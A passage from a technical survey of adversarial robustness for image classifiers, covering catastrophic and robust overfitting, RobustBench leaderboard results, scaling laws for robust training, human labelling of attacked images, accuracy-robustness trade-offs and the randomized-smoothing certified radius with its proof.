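- The weight update needs gradients through both sets of outputs, which costs 4.

Each iteration therefore takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Reusing the clean output from the attack would save one unit. Counted the same way, the seven-step PGD training of Mądry and colleagues takes 17 units, a little under six times as much as ordinary training rather than the rough estimate of eight.

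The number of images adds much more computation. A network trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 processes 5 million images, and the largest run used 100 times as many.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training avoids most of the attack's computation. According to Pan, the strongest one-step methods finish a run in 0.7 to 0.8 hours, while multi-step PGD training takes about two hours. The risk is catastrophic overfitting, which Wong, Rice and Kolter identified in *Fast is better than free* (2020). Partway through training, the network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to PGD but still withstands the one-step attack used in training.

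Pan reproduced the failure by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Validation accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21. Pan then saved the weights more often and found that most of the drop happened within 75 batches. Over one 100-batch interval, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

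A weak multi-step attack can also miss the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% in the same network that ten-step PGD defeated. By then the network's gradients no longer helped weak attacks find damaging perturbations, a defect called gradient masking. The one-step attack had stopped working, so training on its examples was much like training on clean images. Pan found only one early warning, which was that the directions of the one-step attack and PGD began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. A check made once per epoch is too infrequent to catch this.

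Pan suggests that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does almost nothing to pull them back. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while PGD accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. The running average of the weights moves much more slowly, and it kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse.

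Other explanations concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular answer. On this view, the network learns to recognise the one-step perturbation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with Pan's explanation of why training fails to correct the change once it begins.

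Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start the one-step attack from a random point within the budget. *SORA* (2026) describes many later ones, such as adding more noise, adjusting the step size during training, and starting from perturbations saved in earlier epochs. Random starts are unreliable. In the benchmark results Pan lists, they averaged 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. Adding more noise without clipping averaged 47.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. These figures use each run's best checkpoint, so a network that collapses late can still score reasonably well.

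Pan's own remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. In healthy runs it never fell by more than 6.5 points, and in every collapse the first bad epoch brought a drop of at least 9.6 points. Raising the threshold to 10 points reduced one run's final accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.61% to 7.94%, because the reset came an epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated.

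Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, though four successful runs are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. With the reset, accuracy averaged 50.45%, almost the same as multi-step PGD training with weight averaging, in about half the training time. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where Pan took most of the measurements of drift, because there the average eventually drifts too. In one failed run without the reset, validation accuracy under PGD stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the reset would not have been triggered. All of these experiments used ResNet-18-class networks.

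### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training usually avoids a sudden collapse but can fail more slowly. In robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while it gets worse at resisting them on new ones. The two failures look different in the training curves:

| Curve | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
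|---|---|---|
| Robustness to the training attack, on training images | Stays high or jumps | Keeps improving |
| Validation accuracy under 10-step PGD | Falls to near zero within an epoch or a few | Peaks, then declines gradually |
| Clean validation accuracy | Often rises | Stays high |

A developer who plots only the first and third curves would notice neither failure.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that a network could defend at its peak but not at the end of training. The network still classified most of them correctly when unaltered, but its accuracy dropped steeply as the perturbation grew. The most likely cause is that the network memorises noise in individual training images, which bends the decision boundary closer to other images without changing how the network classifies them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features* again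 points to the loss of features that classes share. The labels may also contribute. Gonçalves and colleagues cite evidence from *Soften to Defend* (2024) that training towards complete certainty in the correct label often leads to robust overfitting.

Keeping the best checkpoint limits the damage but loses any benefit from further training. Weight averaging and softer labels allow longer training. Wang and colleagues collected results for several such methods on PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, weight averaging alone reached 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding distillation, in which a network learns from the softer outputs of another network, gave 49.82%. The best earlier method on their list reached 50.75%, so specialised methods add little to simple averaging. Large sets of generated images should also help, because a network that sees each image only once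 or twice has little chance to memorise it.

### Training methods from 2026

Three methods from 2026 aim to reduce the compute needed for training or improve accuracy. Their experiments use much smaller networks than the leading recipe does, so their gains may not carry over to it.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients* replaces the attack with a penalty. It takes the difference between each layer's values before and after the ReLU and passes it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs, which gives a direction in which the output is sensitive. The training then penalizes changes in the network's prediction when the output moves in that direction. An epoch took 12.7 seconds, equivalent to 2.8 PGD steps.

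The method has been shown to work only on MNIST, with a network of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. It matched three-step and 40-step PGD training when the perturbation's ℓ2 length was at most about 1% to 2% of the image's. Perturbations this small are a weak test, because an undefended network still had 98.6% accuracy at 2%. At 7.5%, the size used in PGD training, the method reached 94.9%, against 96.6% for 40-step training and 88.4% for the undefended network. At 15%, it fell to 60.3%, against 76.0% for 40-step training. The penalty also takes more computation as the number of layers grows.

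Gonçalves and colleagues add a small module near the end of the network that can shrink or enlarge the activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. During training, the network learns to make fewer errors with the shrunken activations than with the enlarged ones, and to keep its shrunken outputs similar for clean and attacked images. It uses only the shrunken version for predictions.

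With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 9.5 points, from 49.12% to 58.66%, but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 3.0, from 44.28% to 47.28%. Switching the module off in the trained network lowered accuracy by 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. The rescaling itself therefore raises measured accuracy mostly by making PGD less effective, and most of the real gain comes from the extra training losses. On WideResNet-34-10, the largest network tested, the gain under AutoAttack was 3.4 points. Both AutoAttack gains are smaller than the gain of about six points from weight averaging in Pan's figures, which start from nearly the same ResNet-18 baseline.

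Wang and colleagues' robust alignment uses smaller perturbations for training images near the decision boundary and adds a consistency term. The method makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and attacks each copy. It then blends the attacked copies and trains the network so that its output for the blend matches the same mixture of its outputs for the unattacked copies. The aim is for the network's internal response to change smoothly with the image as long as the label stays the same.

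On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, compared with PGD training. On WideResNet-28-10, the largest network Wang and colleagues tried, clean accuracy was almost unchanged and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.96% to 51.76%. TRADES did slightly better under attack on that network (51.88%), but its clean accuracy was two points lower. When they added their method to a strong existing one that already used weight averaging, accuracy on PreActResNet-18 rose from 50.72% to 51.65% under AutoAttack and by 0.7 points on clean images.

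## What adversarial training gains, costs and leaves exposed

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but AutoAttack with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reduces its accuracy to zero. With adversarial training on 20 million generated images, the same architecture has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists both networks. The gain in robustness here is far larger than the 2.34-point loss of clean accuracy. On harder datasets the loss is much larger, and in all cases the protection is mostly limited to changes that resemble the training attack.

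### The best models on the leaderboard

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen almost every year since Mądry and colleagues published their network, which reaches 44.04% under AutoAttack. The top leaderboard entry from 2019 reaches 59.53%, the top entry from 2020 reaches 65.87%, and the top entry from 2023 reaches 71.07%. The largest network from Bartoldson and colleagues leads with 73.71%. The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024.

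One network scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but ranks second. It is the leading network with an add-on called MeanSparse, which developers insert after adversarial training has finished. MeanSparse suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average values, on the theory that attackers depend on these variations more than the classifier does. RobustBench also reports results for an attack adapted to the add-on, which replaces it with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. The list for RobustBench's CIFAR-100 track has the same pair of tests:

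| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the network was slightly less robust with MeanSparse than without it. The apparent gains of one to two points most likely came from gradient masking.

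*VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust and ordinary models that Niklas Bunzel compiled in July 2026, ranks them by AutoAttack alone, so MeanSparse still comes first on all four tracks. The top scores of 87.28% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget and 62.12% on ImageNet are probably too high for the same reason.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. Bunzel looked up that figure, along with the accuracy of the best ordinary models, for 186 RobustBench entries. The gaps below are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

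| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but only 90 of the 186 models have an exact match. For nearly all the others, Bunzel substituted a related architecture, and including these widens the CIFAR-100 gap to 17.5 points. Even an exact match may understate the loss, since many of the robust networks, unlike the ordinary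 ones, were trained on millions of generated images.

The averages also include four failed defences among the 98 CIFAR-10 models. AutoAttack reduces their accuracy to below 2%, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. These four have higher clean accuracy than the average robust model, so including them makes the average loss of clean accuracy look slightly smaller than it is for defences that work.

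Even the strongest models still lose substantial accuracy on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the ten most robust are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. The gap is 13.1 points on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, which may partly explain why its gap is so large.

Developers can recover some of the lost clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an accurate one. MixedNUTS blends the outputs of two such networks without further training, but users must run both large networks for every prediction. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is 83.08% on clean images and 41.80% under the strongest attack that RobustBench records. The best single network has 75.22% and 42.66%, so mixing gained almost eight points on clean images and lost less than one under attack.

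### How far more computation would help

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on scale by training eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used seven sets of images of different quality and fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

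N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. An FID of zero means perfect images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, but E does not shrink with either. Worse images raise E and lower B, so the final loss is higher and adding more images reduces it less.

The loss here is the TRADES loss, which Bartoldson and colleagues converted to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks:

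accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

Their best network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.7. With these values, the three terms are 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56, which gives a total loss of 0.70 and a predicted accuracy of about 73.6%. The network's actual accuracy was slightly higher, even under AutoAttack, so the formula underestimated it a little. The third term, which scale cannot reduce, makes up four-fifths of the predicted loss. Doubling both the network and the dataset would take four times as much computation and raise accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

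An infinitely large network trained on unlimited images of the same quality would reach about 84% by this formula. With perfect images, E falls to 0.48 and the limit rises to 90%. Approaching that limit is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and they estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ even with unlimited data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top graphics processors of 2024.

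The exact limit is uncertain. A second formula, which Bartoldson and colleagues designed to fit poor images better, has a minimum loss of 0.52 with perfect images, which the same conversion turns into a limit of 87%. Both limits come from extending the straight line well beyond the accuracy of any network in the experiments. They also assume WideResNets and the current training recipe, so a better method might exceed them. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress requires more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

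Scale has a different effect on networks without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 such models on visible changes with no norm limit, including shifted colours, overlaid geometric masks, inserted objects and artistic renderings. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after a change. On average, this rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many weights.

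Large models usually train on large datasets, so each of these two figures partly reflects the other factor. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the benefit of ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while the benefit of ten times as many weights was still 12.5 points. In adversarial training, by contrast, the exponents for network size and dataset size are almost equal. Data quality may account for some of the difference. The most robust of the 36 models, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images were almost as robust.

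The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment. The comparison also does not cover small worst-case perturbations, because none of the attacks used gradients.

### What people see in attacked images

A limit below 100% could mean that networks have a weakness that can't be fixed, or that the attack leaves some test images without a correct answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, then a leading AI model, labelled every attacked image without a time limit. The three people also labelled the original images.

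On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, 7.3% of the full 10,000-image test set. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had added recognisable features of another animal or object. The rest had become too ambiguous to identify.

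These results undermine the assumption that perturbations within a budget of 8/255 preserve the correct label. If a perturbation makes a horse look like a dog, a network that still answers "horse" is robust by the benchmark's definition, even though its answer is wrong by ordinary standards. Attacks on an undefended network rarely produce such images, because they can succeed with changes that are meaningless to people. An attack on a robust network has to change features that matter more to what the image shows.

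If people labelled all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. This is close to the limit from the scaling law, but the match may be partly a coincidence, since the human figure depends on three colleagues and an optimistic assumption about the images they did not see. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The network's new score is somewhat inflated because the researchers looked for invalid images only among its failures. Even so, it is 17 points below the human estimate, so invalid images explain only part of the network's errors.

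Some pictures fool both people and robust networks, which might suggest that the two recognise objects in similar ways. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this by creating images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. Using a network that generates pictures from lists of numbers, they repeatedly adjusted the numbers until the two classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "container ship". They made 1,008 such images using pairs drawn from four leading classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

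Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it, about the same as guessing. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because the two targeted classifiers always gave opposite answers and each human answer matched exactly one of them. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more than the others, but none did. When people's choices were simulated from one classifier's probabilities, that classifier's agreement was at least 85.5%.

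Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models on the same images. This comparison is fairer because none of the images were made to target those models. The models' answers matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time on average, while two people's answers matched 81.3% of the time. There was no sign that more robust models matched people more often. Adversarial training teaches networks to keep their answers constant close to natural images, but it doesn't teach them to match people's category boundaries farther away.

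### Whether the accuracy cost is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a problem in which no training method can produce a robust classifier without losing clean accuracy. Every example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which equals the class with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the class, where η is very small. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but with η = 3/√d the average of all of them indicates the right class more than 99% of the time.

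An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from +η to −η. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03 and the budget is 0.06, which is too small to flip the strong feature because that would take a change of 2. If p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. One that relies on the weak features can exceed 99% accuracy on clean examples, but under attack most of its evidence favours the wrong class.

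The conflict arises because attacked examples of one class can look exactly like clean examples of the other. After the attack, an example of class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. A clean example of class −1 looks the same when its strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier has to answer −1 on such inputs to be accurate and +1 to be robust. They make up 5% of the clean examples but 95% of the attacked ones, so the exchange rate is 19 to 1:

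robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × clean error rate

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

A shortage of data could also explain the loss of accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) considered two classes that form overlapping bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. For a suitable amount of overlap, one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but any method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d to learn a robust one. A classifier learned from one example has a small error in each of its d weights. On clean inputs these errors mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes them add up.

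In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) challenged the relevance of the first construction by measuring how far apart the classes are in real datasets. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget. An attacker therefore cannot turn one class's photograph into another's, though this is possible in the constructed problem. A classifier that gives every input the label of its nearest photograph would be both accurate and robust on this collection. Such a classifier does poorly on new images, so the measurement proves that a solution exists but not that a network can learn it. Yang and colleagues blamed current training methods for the loss of accuracy.

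Leaderboard results support the view that much of the loss of clean accuracy comes from limited data and imperfect methods. Between the network of Mądry and colleagues and the best one from 2024, clean accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.68% and robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points, so the two are not in strict conflict. The architecture cannot explain all of this improvement, because a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 1 million generated images in 2021 has 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy, while the 2023 version trained with 20 million has 92.44% and 67.31%. The later images were also of better quality, so the gain may not come from their number alone.

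Accuracy and robustness probably still conflict to some extent at the usual perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues measured distances between existing photographs, but the human study found that an attack can make a horse look like a dog without bringing it near any photograph of a dog. A classifier cannot match both the benchmark label and a human's label on such an image. With a fixed network, dataset and training recipe, a developer also has to trade accuracy against robustness, as the TRADES results for different values of β show. More data and better methods reduce this trade-off but have not yet eliminated it.

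### Perturbations outside the training budget

A network can lose its robustness when attackers only slightly exceed the budget used in training, as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did. Training with a larger budget would at best partly fix this for CIFAR-10. It would let attackers change the apparent class of more images, and the network would learn to ignore differences that people use to tell objects apart.

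Adversarial training against one norm also leaves a network exposed to some of the changes allowed under another, because neither set of changes contains the other. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows small changes to all 3,072 values of an image, with a total ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by about 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ budget does.

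Adversarial training can leave a network highly vulnerable to kinds of perturbation it wasn't trained on, such as changes to a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested an attack that may change any 50 pixels of an ImageNet picture, about one in a thousand at the usual resolution. Under this attack, two ResNet-50 networks had accuracies of 7.4% and 7.8% on 500 images. The networks are named Salman and Wong, so they are probably two widely used networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

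Training against several norms at once can be harder than training against one. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this with a construction much like that of Tsipras and colleagues. They added a second attacker with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes. This attacker can use the whole budget to flip the strong feature. If the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an example of class +1, and the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an example of class −1, the two examples look the same. No classifier can therefore do better than guessing when either attack is possible, although it is easy to withstand just one of them.

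Tramèr and Boneh found a similar conflict in experiments. An MNIST network they trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together reached only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* offers a partial remedy, a training attack that at each step tries a move suited to each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 47.0% of images correctly under all three kinds of attack, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

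Much larger datasets may also improve robustness across norms. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a faster training framework, and applied it to DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. The largest network beat the earlier ImageNet records for robust accuracy by 11.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks, 14.2 under ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 under ℓ1 attacks. Robustness to different norms can therefore improve together when developers add enough data and computation, even if a trade-off between them remains at any fixed scale.

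Some changes that cause classification errors are large in every norm but leave the object obvious to people. Zimmerli and colleagues laid semi-transparent geometric masks over ImageNet pictures and fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks with half of the training images masked. The networks then handled masks of new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not masks in new colours. As with training against a norm budget, the protection extended to some variations on the training attack but not to others that a person would hardly consider different.

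Six people labelled images covered by the hardest mask pattern and stayed above 93% accuracy at every opacity. An ordinary ResNet-50 had trouble even at the lowest opacity. The same architecture came close to human accuracy after fine-tuning on masks, but at the highest opacity the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised.

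## Building a smoothed classifier and computing its certificate

Adversarial training gives no proof that a network will withstand an attack nobody has tried. Certification methods supply such proofs, mostly by analysing the network itself. Exact methods determine whether any allowed change to the input can alter the network's answer, but by 2019 researchers had run them only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations. Methods that need less computation track the range of values each layer could produce, but they sometimes fail to certify an input that is safe. At that point, nobody had made either kind work on networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers on noisy copies of the input, so it works with networks of any size or design.

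### Turning a network into a vote

Start with any classifier f that returns a label, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + z) = c ), where z ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise z contains a separate random number for each input value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The developer chooses the noise level σ and uses it for every input.

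Noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud moves with it. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of the cloud that f assigns to each class can change only a little. This holds even if f's prediction changes abruptly between nearby points.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, its typical ℓ2 length is 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, while the radii in the results below are at most 3. The noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions, so its component along the attacker's direction typically has a length of only about 0.5.

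The guarantee holds for any f, but g is accurate only if f classifies noisy images correctly. An ordinary network is not trained on such images and may misclassify them. The basic remedy is to train f on images with Gaussian noise added at the same level σ, and later methods improve on this.

### Two earlier bounds

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first guarantee of this kind. Differential privacy is a standard for computing statistics from a database without revealing any one person's record. It requires enough randomness that a small change to the database barely changes the distribution of outputs. For a randomised computation A, two databases d and d′ that differ slightly, and any set S of outputs, the condition is

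P( A(d) ∈ S ) ≤ e^β · P( A(d′) ∈ S ) + γ

Smaller values of β and γ mean stronger privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixel values as the records. Suppose the top class has probability pA at the original image and no other class has more than pB. After the attack, the top class has at least (pA − γ)/e^β and any other class has at most e^β · pB + γ. The answer therefore stays the same if

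pA > e^(2β) · pB + (1 + e^β) · γ

A result from the privacy literature gives the noise needed for a change of ℓ2 length r: σ = (r/β) · √(2 ln(1.25/γ)), for β up to 1. Given σ, the defender looks for the β and γ that certify the largest r.

Their system, PixelDP, averages the network's class scores over the noise instead of counting votes, but the argument is the same. It reached 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and lost 8.5 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10. These were the first certificates for ImageNet. To avoid retraining a large classifier, Lecuyer and colleagues placed a small denoising network in front of an existing classifier and added the noise inside the denoising network.

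Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained larger radii with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It has an adjustable order a, which is greater than 1 here. Two clouds of Gaussian noise whose centres are ‖δ‖ apart have a divergence of a‖δ‖²/(2σ²), and passing both clouds through the same classifier cannot increase it. Li and colleagues worked out the smallest divergence that two sets of class probabilities can have if they have different winners. A perturbation too short to produce that divergence cannot change the answer, which gives the condition

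‖δ‖² < −(2σ²/a) · log( 1 − pA − pB + 2M ), with M = ( ½(pA^(1−a) + pB^(1−a)) )^(1/(1−a))

The defender can use whichever value of a gives the largest radius. In simulations, this radius was more than twice PixelDP's when the top class was far ahead of the runner-up, as it usually is.

### The radius

Both bounds are smaller than they need to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can justify:

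R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the certified radius. For every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 length below R, g(x + δ) = g(x).
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- pA is the probability that f returns the top class on a noisy copy of x, or any lower bound on it.
- pB is the probability of the runner-up, or any upper bound on it.
- Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position on the curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

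With two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). The radius grows with the noise level σ and with the gap between pA and pB. But more noise also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers pA, so no single σ is best for every purpose.

The formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies a larger radius than the earlier bounds. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.989 and pB = 0.011, it gives a radius of about 1.15, compared with about 0.94 from the bound of Li and colleagues and about 0.28 from that of Lecuyer and colleagues.

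### Proof for two classes

Call the classes A and B. We know only that the base classifier f returns A on at least a fraction pA of the noisy copies of x, where pA is more than one half. We want to show that f also returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. Among all classifiers that satisfy the condition at x, the proof finds the one that returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ, then determines when it still returns A more than half the time.

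1. **Compare the two clouds.** Take a noisy image at position x + u. The ratio of its probability density in the shifted cloud to its density in the original cloud is

   exp( (2δ·u − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²) )

Here δ·u is the sum of the products of matching entries of δ and u. The ratio depends only on how far u lies in the direction of δ. Points far along that direction are more common in the shifted cloud, and points on the opposite side are less common.

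2. **Build the worst classifier.** It must assign a share pA of the original cloud to A, but should keep as little of the shifted cloud as possible in A. It therefore fills A with the points that have the lowest ratio, starting on the side opposite δ, until it has used up the share pA. The result is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so the worst classifier is linear.

3. **Check that no other classifier is worse.** Let t be the ratio at the boundary. Another classifier with the same share of the original cloud must give up some points inside this region and take an equal share from outside. The points it gives up have ratios of at most t, and those it takes have ratios above t. The exchange can only add to A's share of the shifted cloud. If the classifier assigns more than pA of the original cloud to A, that also only adds to A's share.

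4. **Locate the boundary.** Along any one direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A share pA of the original cloud lies on A's side if the boundary is at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x.

5. **Shift the cloud.** The attack moves the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖. The remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖, so A's share becomes

   Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

6. **Require more than half.** Φ of a number exceeds one half exactly when the number is positive. The answer therefore stays A whenever ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

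Steps 2 and 3 are a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. According to the lemma, the test that detects the most true cases at a given false-alarm rate sets a threshold on this same density ratio.

For example, suppose f returns A on 90% of noisy copies and σ = 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 shifts the noisy copies by one standard deviation and can reduce A's share to Φ(0.28), or 61%, but no lower.

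With more than two classes, the same argument applies to A and to each other class separately. In the worst case, the region classified as B lies at the far end of the cloud in the direction of δ, and B's share grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this equal to A's reduced share and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula for R.

### What tightness means

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their bound is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier that has the observed probabilities at x but for which g's prediction changes. In the two-class case, this is the linear classifier from the proof. Certifying a larger ℓ2 radius from the same pA, pB and σ therefore requires more information about f.

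A particular smoothed network may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the input is a single number. Suppose σ = 1 and f returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, about 46% of the noisy copies fall in the B interval, so A wins narrowly and the certified radius is only 0.1. At any other x, fewer copies fall in the interval, so A wins by more. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A everywhere, and no perturbation can change its output.

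Two-class linear classifiers have no such gap. Smoothing leaves their answers unchanged, and the certified radius equals the exact distance to the decision boundary.

### The same result as a speed limit

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a shorter proof based on how fast the vote can change. A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by no more than a fixed amount per unit of distance. Let p(x) be the probability that f returns a given class on a noisy copy of x. The function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is then Lipschitz with constant 1/σ:

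| Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x)) | ≤ ‖δ‖/σ

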